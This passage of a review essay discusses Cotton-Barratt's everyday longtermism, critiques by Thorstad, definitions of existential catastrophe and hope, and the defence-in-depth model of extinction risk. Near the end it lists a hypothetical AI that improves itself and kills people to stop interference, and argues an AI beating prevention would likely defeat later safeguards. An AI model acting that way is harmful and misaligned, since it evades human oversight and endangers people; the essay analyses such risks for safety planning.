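- The best remaining opportunities might be very small ones. If many people are searching for ways to help, they will find the large, excellent opportunities first. Nobody has much reason to search for one that takes ten minutes and is open to a single person.

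The last reason, which he called speculative, applies the idea of outstanding opportunities to everyday life. An obvious weakness is that opportunities nobody has looked for are hard to find.

He combined the proxy with a recommendation to follow commonsense morality, for example by being reliable and not misleading people. This was partly to guard against naive utilitarianism, by which he meant pursuing good results while losing sight of indirect harms. He pictured being strategic and being good as separate dimensions. Strategic people move into work where their actions have larger effects, so someone who becomes more strategic without becoming more principled may do more damage. His recommendation partly answers Kokotajlo and Oprea, since ordinary honesty should prevent some of the worst mistakes, but it won't help an honest person who is wrong about the facts.

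Cotton-Barratt also expected commonsense morality to be roughly right for the long term, because societies have kept the rules that served them well. He called this speculative too, and wanted to find out which rules longtermists could gently drop.

In another post, Cotton-Barratt reached a similar conclusion by considering character. He assumed that the future depends heavily on a few critical moments, such as the arrival of a powerful technology or the writing of a constitution. Since nobody can say when these moments will come or exactly what should happen in them, he argued that the best available predictor of a good outcome is whether the people and institutions involved have the right virtues. Things could go wrong because these people don't foresee a problem, don't care enough about it or can't prevent it. He looked for virtues that make each failure less likely, such as foresight,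 integrity and competence.

Most people will never be present at such a moment, but they can encourage these virtues in people who might be, or in people who will influence them. They also need to practice the virtues themselves, because others distrust hypocrites. This is a better argument for Elmo's dinner parties than any forecast of what his guests will do. It still depends on virtues passing from person to person without weakening, and Cotton-Barratt gave no measurements of this.

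### Better uses of time and money

Commenters on the 2021 post worried that everyday longtermism would dilute the movement's priorities. People might put their energy into small good deeds and feel they had done their share, and the movement might become known for pleasant but unimportant advice. One commenter, a former teacher, thought a typical teacher would do more good by giving more, and more effectively, than by trying to shape pupils' moral outlook.

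Cotton-Barratt replied that the examples were never meant to be the best things people could do. Everyone has to make ordinary decisions anyway, and these give people practice in longtermist judgement. He agreed that longtermists should be open about which activities matter most.

Another commenter thought targeted uses of money wouldn't run out for a long time. The world could easily spend a trillion dollars a year on climate change. To provide that much, about 300 million people in rich countries would each have to give 10% of a $30,000 income.

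Cotton-Barratt answered with rough estimates of how high total spending would have to be for each of his examples to do about as much good as donating, for the same effort. The value of a donation falls as total spending grows. He guessed that Clara's management would match donating when longtermist projects received between $1bn and $10bn a year, and that voting for a trustworthy candidate despite disagreeing with some of their policies would match it at between $100bn and $1 trillion. He called the numbers "super crude" and left out the value of practice.

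The figures in the previous section suggest that AI safety and biosecurity now get roughly $2bn a year between them. If so, Clara's approach is already within its range, but spending would have to grow about fiftyfold before the vote competed with a donation. By his own numbers, the objection is right about some everyday acts and wrong about others.

He also said that the case is weaker for people who expect the critical moments soon. He guessed that everyday longtermism has very little influence on anything in the next decade or two, and matters most for events more than 50 or 100 years away.

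A discussion group took up his question and wrote short scenes of its own. In one, a manager wants to hire an applicant who doesn't meet the formal requirements. She trusts her own judgement but wouldn't trust a hundred other managers to make the same exception, so she follows the rules. Cotton-Barratt liked the method but doubted whether all the norms were good, and warned against promoting norms that make little difference.

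### Thorstad's three limits

The philosopher David Thorstad tests the premise more thoroughly in *The scope of longtermism* (2021). He cites Cotton-Barratt's advice on dinner-table conversation as an example of how far some people extend longtermism. He argues against what he calls swamping longtermism, the view that the best option is often one whose expected long-term benefits exceed the expected short-term effects of any available option. He gives three reasons why such options are rare.

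The first is rapid diminution, meaning that the probability of a long-term effect falls quickly as its size grows. Even huge events often leave fewer traces than expected. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, and half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant economic differences between the most and least heavily bombed areas. If bombing a city often doesn't change its long-run economy, a good conversation probably won't have much long-run effect either. However, these studies measured population and wealth, whereas Cotton-Barratt hopes to pass on habits and values, which may last longer. Thorstad mentions possible examples of such lasting effects, including the plough's influence on gender roles, but notes that they are few and disputed.

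Washing out is the tendency of possible good and bad effects to cancel. The Roman sack of Carthage changed Western history, but even now it is difficult to say whether for better or worse. Elmo's guests might use their clearer thinking to prevent a disaster or to run a harmful company more efficiently. Cotton-Barratt would presumably reply that wiser and less corrupt people do better on average. That is a reasonable guess about direction and enough to prevent complete cancellation, but it leaves the size of the remaining benefit unknown.

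Option unawareness means that people can choose only among the options they have thought of. Treating a particular group of seventeen children for blindness, on exactly the right days, might greatly improve the world's future. But a donor with $5,000 has no way of finding those children, and in practice chooses between half a dozen charities. This limit counts strongly against Cotton-Barratt's hope for small opportunities that everyone else has missed, but less against general rules such as honesty, which people can follow without finding a special case.

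Thorstad accepts that none of the three limits applies to some decisions. His example is the Space Guard Survey, which has mapped about 95% of the large asteroids near Earth for $70m. Using the lowest estimate of 10 trillion future lives, he puts its cost at about $7 per expected future life, compared with several thousand dollars to save a life today. He seems to have left out one of his own inputs, the roughly one in 6,000 chance of a large impact this century. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000 per life, so the survey saves lives for less than today's charities only if the expected number of future lives is at least ten times higher. Many estimates are far higher than that, so his example probably still holds.

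In the version accepted by the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, Thorstad is more sceptical. He wrote in the working paper's introduction that longtermism's scope "may be narrower" than many longtermists suppose, but in the new introduction he writes that it is "far narrower". He now attributes rapid diminution to most options, having earlier attributed it to many. He is more cautious about the asteroid survey, which he now says "may perhaps" have been a case of swamping longtermism.

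A critic on the Forum replied that anyone deciding where to give a dollar can give it to asteroid monitoring, so every such decision includes an option with swamping long-term benefits. Others doubted that monitoring still needs the money and pointed out that most longtermists fund other things. Even if the reply works for donations, it doesn't resolve Elmo's case. It suggests that he should cancel the party and send the money to astronomers, which repeats the objection about better uses.

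Thorstad's limits weaken Cotton-Barratt's premise more than they weaken his advice. The premise, that indirect effects outweigh observable ones, is close to the view Thorstad attacks. But Thorstad explicitly allows for cases in which the long-term effects are smaller and still point to the best option. If Elmo is giving a party anyway, asking about the future takes no extra effort, so even a tiny expected benefit is enough reason to ask. Clara's colleagues benefit from honest management now, whatever happens in 50 years.

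### One person's choices and a whole society's

The two ideas mostly apply to different decisions. Heavy tails matter for resources that could go almost anywhere, such as a donation or a career. Everyday longtermism is about decisions that people can't avoid, where the alternatives are usually much closer in value. The ideas conflict when an everyday act uses time or money that could have gone to something far better. In those cases, the evidence favours the outstanding opportunity, if someone can identify it.

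If millions of people were involved, the best opportunities would run out long before everyone had one, and most people's influence would come from how they did their ordinary jobs. In his 2021 post, Cotton-Barratt noted that newcomers naturally ask what the world would look like if everyone agreed with longtermism. He and Rose Hadshar returned to the subject in a 2025 chapter for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, which considered what a longtermist society would be like. They started from the modest claim that most people already agree that future people matter.

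An essay on the Forum accepted that claim and called a moderate form of longtermism uncontroversial in principle, but criticized the collection for neglecting how hard it is to win over the general public. This gap is especially serious for everyday longtermism, because two of Cotton-Barratt's three reasons for wanting it concern small acts and large numbers of supporters. Most people may agree that future generations matter without changing how they vote, manage others or talk at dinner.

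## Existential hope and layered defences against extinction

Thorstad's asteroid survey guards against extinction, the clearest example of an existential catastrophe. Other cases are harder to classify, so Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed a new definition.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe includes only extinction. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) tests this definition with a story about a totalitarian regime that takes over the world, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and leaves nobody a way to escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and the last people die. By the simple definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, although the regime had done the worst of the damage long before.

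Nick Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe, because it covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential for desirable development. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then changed the story to give humanity a slight chance of escape. If this version of the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out something we should avoid for exactly the same reasons. If it is one and humanity later escapes, the loss of potential wasn't permanent, though the definition requires it to be.

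Their own definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 before the takeover, life under the regime is worth nothing, and there is a 5% chance of escaping to a future worth 100. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 5. If the regime later closes the last escape route, expected value falls from 5 to 0, which is a second catastrophe. "Value" here means whatever we care about, so people with different ethical views can share the definition but disagree about which events it covers.

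If humanity escapes, expected value rises from 5 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of such an event. Their main historical example is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the planet's future.

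The name "existential hope" was a compromise. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that it sounds like the opposite of existential despair. Cotton-Barratt replied that earlier drafts had used only "existential eucatastrophe", which had the right meaning, but that most people would notice "catastrophe" in it and assume something bad.

### Greaves's repairs

The philosopher Hilary Greaves prefers a definition close to the 2015 one, but thinks it needs more detail. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, first asks what the loss is a fraction of. Imagine that the universe has an expected value of 1,000, and that 900 of this belongs to aliens whom humanity will never meet. Human extinction would then destroy only a tenth of the total. She therefore measures the loss against the value that would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. In simplified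 notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given extinction now)]

where E(V) is expected value and α is a large fraction. She suggests that 90% would do for α, but that 50% would also be reasonable.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind for the expected value calculation, but Greaves prefers the probabilities that the available evidence supports. She points out that if the laws of physics are deterministic, the objective probability of what actually happens is always 1, so no event could ever change expected value.

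This creates a new problem. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, but its subjects still reasonably hope that a rebellion could succeed. When they discover the truth, the expected value of the future, judged by their evidence, collapses, even though the catastrophe has already happened. Greaves's solution is to ask what the discovery would cause, rather than what it would be evidence for. Learning about the dictatorship's hold on power doesn't strengthen it, so the discovery isn't a catastrophe.

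She also adds the word "permanent", to exclude a huge but brief burst of suffering after which life returns to normal. This could revive the puzzle about the regime with a slight chance of escape, but not if "permanent" means only that prospects are worse for the whole of the future, as judged at the time of the takeover.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord have since suggested to Greaves that a definition of existential catastrophe that makes no reference to value might have some advantages. She is unconvinced, partly because the only such definition available is extinction, which leaves out dictatorships.

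### Ord's return to potential

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This is much closer to Bostrom's definition than to the one Ord wrote with Cotton-Barratt in 2015. According to Greaves, most of the literature also defines the term by lost potential, so the 2015 definition hasn't become standard.

A post for the research group Convergence Analysis quotes Ord on the difficult case. He includes futures with "some remote chance of recovery" and deliberately leaves the threshold vague. This settles the puzzle about the regime by stipulation but doesn't explain how to measure potential.

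Greaves considers three ways of measuring humanity's potential. It could be the value of the best future that is still possible, but then a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would destroy almost none of it, since the best future remains open. It could be the value we would expect if humanity acted as well as possible from now on, but people worry about permanent dictatorship because they don't expect humanity to act that well. The third option is expected value, which would make the two kinds of definition equivalent.

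The choice of definition can still affect which events count as existential catastrophes. If α is 50%, an event that destroyed 60% of the future's expected value would qualify under Greaves's definition but not under Ord's, which requires that very little of our potential remains.

### Is existential hope a separate goal?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that some people were already working to increase existential hope, by steering towards a world well prepared for whatever obstacles come. Greaves finds the connection obscure. If the obstacles are further threats of catastrophe, preparing for them is just a general way of reducing existential risk.

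She makes the point with an abstract model, which numbers make easier to follow. Suppose the future is worth 100 if some good event happens, 10 if it doesn't, and nothing if humanity goes extinct.

| Chance of the good event | Expected value now | Change if it happens | Change if it becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9 | +89.1 | −0.9 |
| 50% | 55 | +45 | −45 |
| 99% | 99.1 | +0.9 | −89.1 |

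In the middle row, success is a eucatastrophe and failure is a catastrophe, so making success more likely both increases hope and reduces risk. The two goals differ only in the other rows. When success is almost certain, there is a lot to lose and little to gain. When success is very unlikely, failure would hardly change anything, so the concept of existential risk misses the potential gain that existential hope describes.

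The two also differ in ordinary language. People would call founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet an event, but they wouldn't say that of never founding one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had made a similar point about planets where life fails to arise. They thought it easier to describe this as a missed eucatastrophe than as a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

Greaves leaves open whether people can do much to bring about any plausible eucatastrophe. Her examples of possible future eucatastrophes include space settlement, human enhancement and friendly advanced AI. The concept seems most useful for long shots like these, where it is also hardest to know whether any effort helps.

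### A phrase with a looser meaning

Most later users of "existential hope" have kept its optimism without the mathematics. An encyclopedia article, *Existential hope*, credits the term to Cotton-Barratt and Ord and describes a programme of that name at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit. The programme collects material about very good long-term futures, runs a podcast and awards an annual prize for memes. A eucatastrophe has to be much better than what we already expected, so a very good future isn't necessarily one.

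The article's definition adds that people must commit to bringing about the improvements. The 2015 report has no such condition, and its examples include the origin of life, which nobody committed to bringing about. The article also mentions the anthropologist Beth Singler, who studied existential hope and existential despair as paired stories people tell about AI. The reader on the Forum had predicted this contrast.

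The longest treatment is by the philosopher SJ Beard, who spent a decade at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to Cherry (2025, *Book review*). The publisher's summary of Beard's *Existential Hope* (2025) presents the book as a response to an epidemic of existential anxiety. Beard argues in the book that people need to overcome a feeling of individual powerlessness and discover the hopes they share.

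An announcement from the Cambridge centre, CSER, describes more exactly what Beard means by the term: humanity may be the first species on Earth able to foresee its own destruction and shape its future to avoid it. In the 2015 report's terms, this is mostly about reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt and Ord introduced the phrase, but its use in a title is poor evidence that a writer has adopted their concept.

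### Three chances to stop a catastrophe

The 2020 paper on defence in depth deals only with extinction, which avoids most of these problems of definition. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, began by asking why so few harmful events threaten to kill everyone. Their answer is that an event has to get past three layers of defence:

- Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening at all.
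- Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe.
- Resilience keeps some people alive after a global catastrophe and lets them recover.

They then classified risks by how the risks get past each layer, starting with a classification by origin. Some risks are natural. Others start with a small group, which may not foresee the harm (an unseen risk), may foresee it without intending it (an accident) or may intend it (a malicious risk). When very many people are involved, the corresponding classes are latent risks, such as the early burning of fossil fuels; commons risks, where people know about the damage but fail to coordinate; and conflicts.

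The second classification, scaling, sorts risks by how they become global. A large risk is already global before anyone can respond. A leverage risk grows enormously in a few steps, often through a system that concentrates power, such as the command of nuclear weapons. A cascading risk grows in many smaller steps, as an epidemic does, which gives people more chances to stop it.

The endgame is the last stage, when a global catastrophe finishes humanity off. It may be everywhere (ubiquity), travel with people (vector) or deliberately hunt them down (agency). It may also kill indirectly, by ruining the environment people live in (habitat) or by removing an ability they need for long-term survival (capability). The paper classifies five examples:

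| Scenario | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid causes a long winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, followed by a nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
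| An AI system improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

The classes are useful because they separate threats that need different defences, such as the two nuclear wars, which a standard list would put together under "nuclear war". Better warning systems could prevent the first war but would do little about the second, which calls for diplomacy beforehand and help with rebuilding afterwards.

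Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called the AI scenario speculative. They classed it as unseen because nobody then knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. If developers come to foresee the danger and partly understand it, the same scenario becomes an accident risk. Their advice for accidents includes failsafe designs, insurance, and sometimes replacing a technology with a safer one. Resilience is especially difficult against an agent, which can anticipate people's survival plans and act against them.

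### Multiplying the layers

The probability that a given risk causes extinction is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience. If c is 0.1, g is 0.2 and e is 0.05, p is 0.001, or one in a thousand.

Halving any of the three halves p to 0.0005. Subtracting the same amount from each has unequal effects:

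| Change | New value of p |
|---|---|
| Cut c from 0.10 to 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| Cut g from 0.20 to 0.19 | 0.00095 |
| Cut e from 0.05 to 0.04 | 0.0008 |

Cutting a layer's chance of failure by 0.01 helps more if that chance is 0.05 than if it is 0.2, because it removes a fifth of the chance rather than a twentieth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing layers by how many times the available money could halve each one's chance of failure.

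A layer of defence that almost always fails may not be worth improving. For example, the probability g that a large asteroid impact causes a global catastrophe is close to 1 and very hard to reduce. The paper recommends spending on prevention, such as finding and deflecting asteroids, and on resilience, such as securing food supplies.

For most other risks, Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend spending on all three layers, because each has diminishing returns. This holds only if the budget is large enough. Suppose the first halving of e (through resilience) costs $1m, the second $2m and the third $4m, while the first halving of c (through prevention) costs $3m. Someone with $3m should spend it all on resilience, which buys two halvings instead of one. Paying for prevention too becomes worthwhile only at $6m. So a small foundation could accept the argument and still fund only one layer.

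### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one risk at a time, so a government can't use it to decide how to divide its money between asteroids and pandemics. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit this, and suggest that later researchers could model several risks together.

They also admit that they left out interactions between layers. Restricting travel during a pandemic is a good response, but it might delay research on a treatment that would have made the disease survivable. The formula still holds in such cases because g and e are conditional probabilities, but it would be a mistake to assume that halving g leaves e unchanged.

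Some dangers weaken several layers of defence without threatening extinction themselves. A regional war, for example, can damage the international cooperation that many defences need. The paper compares this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, when two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, leaving the airport too congested to keep taxiing planes off the runway as usual. The paper concludes that reducing these underlying factors could do more to manage extinction risk than choosing how to divide money between layers.

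A commenter on the Forum objected that prevention should get more money than response, and response more than resilience, since smaller catastrophes are much more likely than extinction. The example above supports this. Halving either c or e halves the chance of extinction, but only halving c also cuts the chance of any catastrophe from 10% to 5% and of a global one from 2% to 1%, so prevention is better if the two cost the same.

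Cotton-Barratt replied that the paper was explicitly about extinction, and agreed that society should lean towards response and especially prevention, because they also serve its other values. This limits the paper's advice considerably, since few governments or donors care only about extinction. But it doesn't justify ignoring resilience, where the first halving may take much less effort because so few people have worked on it.

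### Engineers and civilisational collapse

Toby Ord is the first person thanked for comments in the paper, and his book was published the same year, so both works came from the same small circle of researchers. A better test of the paper's influence is whether people outside that circle have used it.

Lawrence's *Civilisation Resilience* (2023), a guide for engineers, reproduces the three layers and the formula with full credit, then adapts them to the collapse of civilisation by changing what the last layer has to prevent. Lawrence says the model applies equally well to collapse because collapse comes before extinction. That isn't true of every risk (a gamma-ray burst could kill everyone directly), but the adapted version doesn't depend on collapse always coming first.

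The guide uses the example of a solar storm that cuts off North America's electricity for weeks. Protecting the world's power grids could cost $100bn, while preparing to meet basic needs without electricity could cost up to $50m. If each reduced the risk of collapse by 10%, the preparations would be 2,000 times as cost-effective. The 10% is only illustrative, so the comparison is a demonstration of how to use the model, not a funding recommendation.

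Other things being equal, Lawrence ranks the layers in the same order as the Forum commenter, but adds that resilience is often the most neglected layer and so may offer more impact. This applies the older test of neglectedness to the layers. The guide is good evidence that Lawrence credited the idea and adopted its wording, but it doesn't report that any engineer or funder changed plans.

### Defence in depth in AI safety

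The phrase "defence in depth" is now common in AI safety, but it comes from military strategy, and engineers were using it long before 2020. In a nuclear power station, for example, it means having several safeguards so that others still work when one fails. Safety researchers often use the psychologist James Reason's image of the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up.

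Recent work on AI mostly draws on this older tradition. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how to keep dangerous knowledge out of AI models, cites Reason's 1990 work when it introduces the principle. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Dung and Mai trace the idea to Reason and a handbook chapter on safety engineering, and don't cite the 2020 paper.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science written for governments, also uses the Swiss cheese image. Its example is disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce infections although none is completely effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) repeats the example and adds a diagram of the cheese. Sandberg was one of the 2026 report's informal reviewers, so it has at least one personal link to the 2020 paper, but its explanation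 of the term does not use that paper's three layers.

The closest resemblance is in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which treats incident response and resilience as a pillar of risk management, particularly where prevention is difficult. It uses all three of the paper's terms, but describes the pillar as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to risks. This is close to the United Nations' standard definition of resilience, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues quote in a note to explain that they usually mean something narrower.

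In engineering, defence in depth usually means redundant safeguards, each meant to be enough by itself. In the 2020 paper, the layers come into play one after another as the disaster grows. A company that puts three filters on a chatbot has defence in depth in the engineering sense, but all three filters belong to the paper's prevention layer.

Dung and Mai's main argument nevertheless applies to both versions. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and judged that the cheapest and easiest to use, including training on human feedback, share almost all of their weaknesses.

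The same thing could happen with prevention, response and resilience. An AI system that could get past prevention would probably also be good at defeating the other two. If c is still 0.1 but g is 0.8 and e is 0.5, the chance of extinction is 4%, forty times the earlier figure. Anyone who uses the formula for AI therefore needs to estimate g and e for a system that has already beaten prevention, and experience with earthquakes or epidemics is a poor guide to those values.
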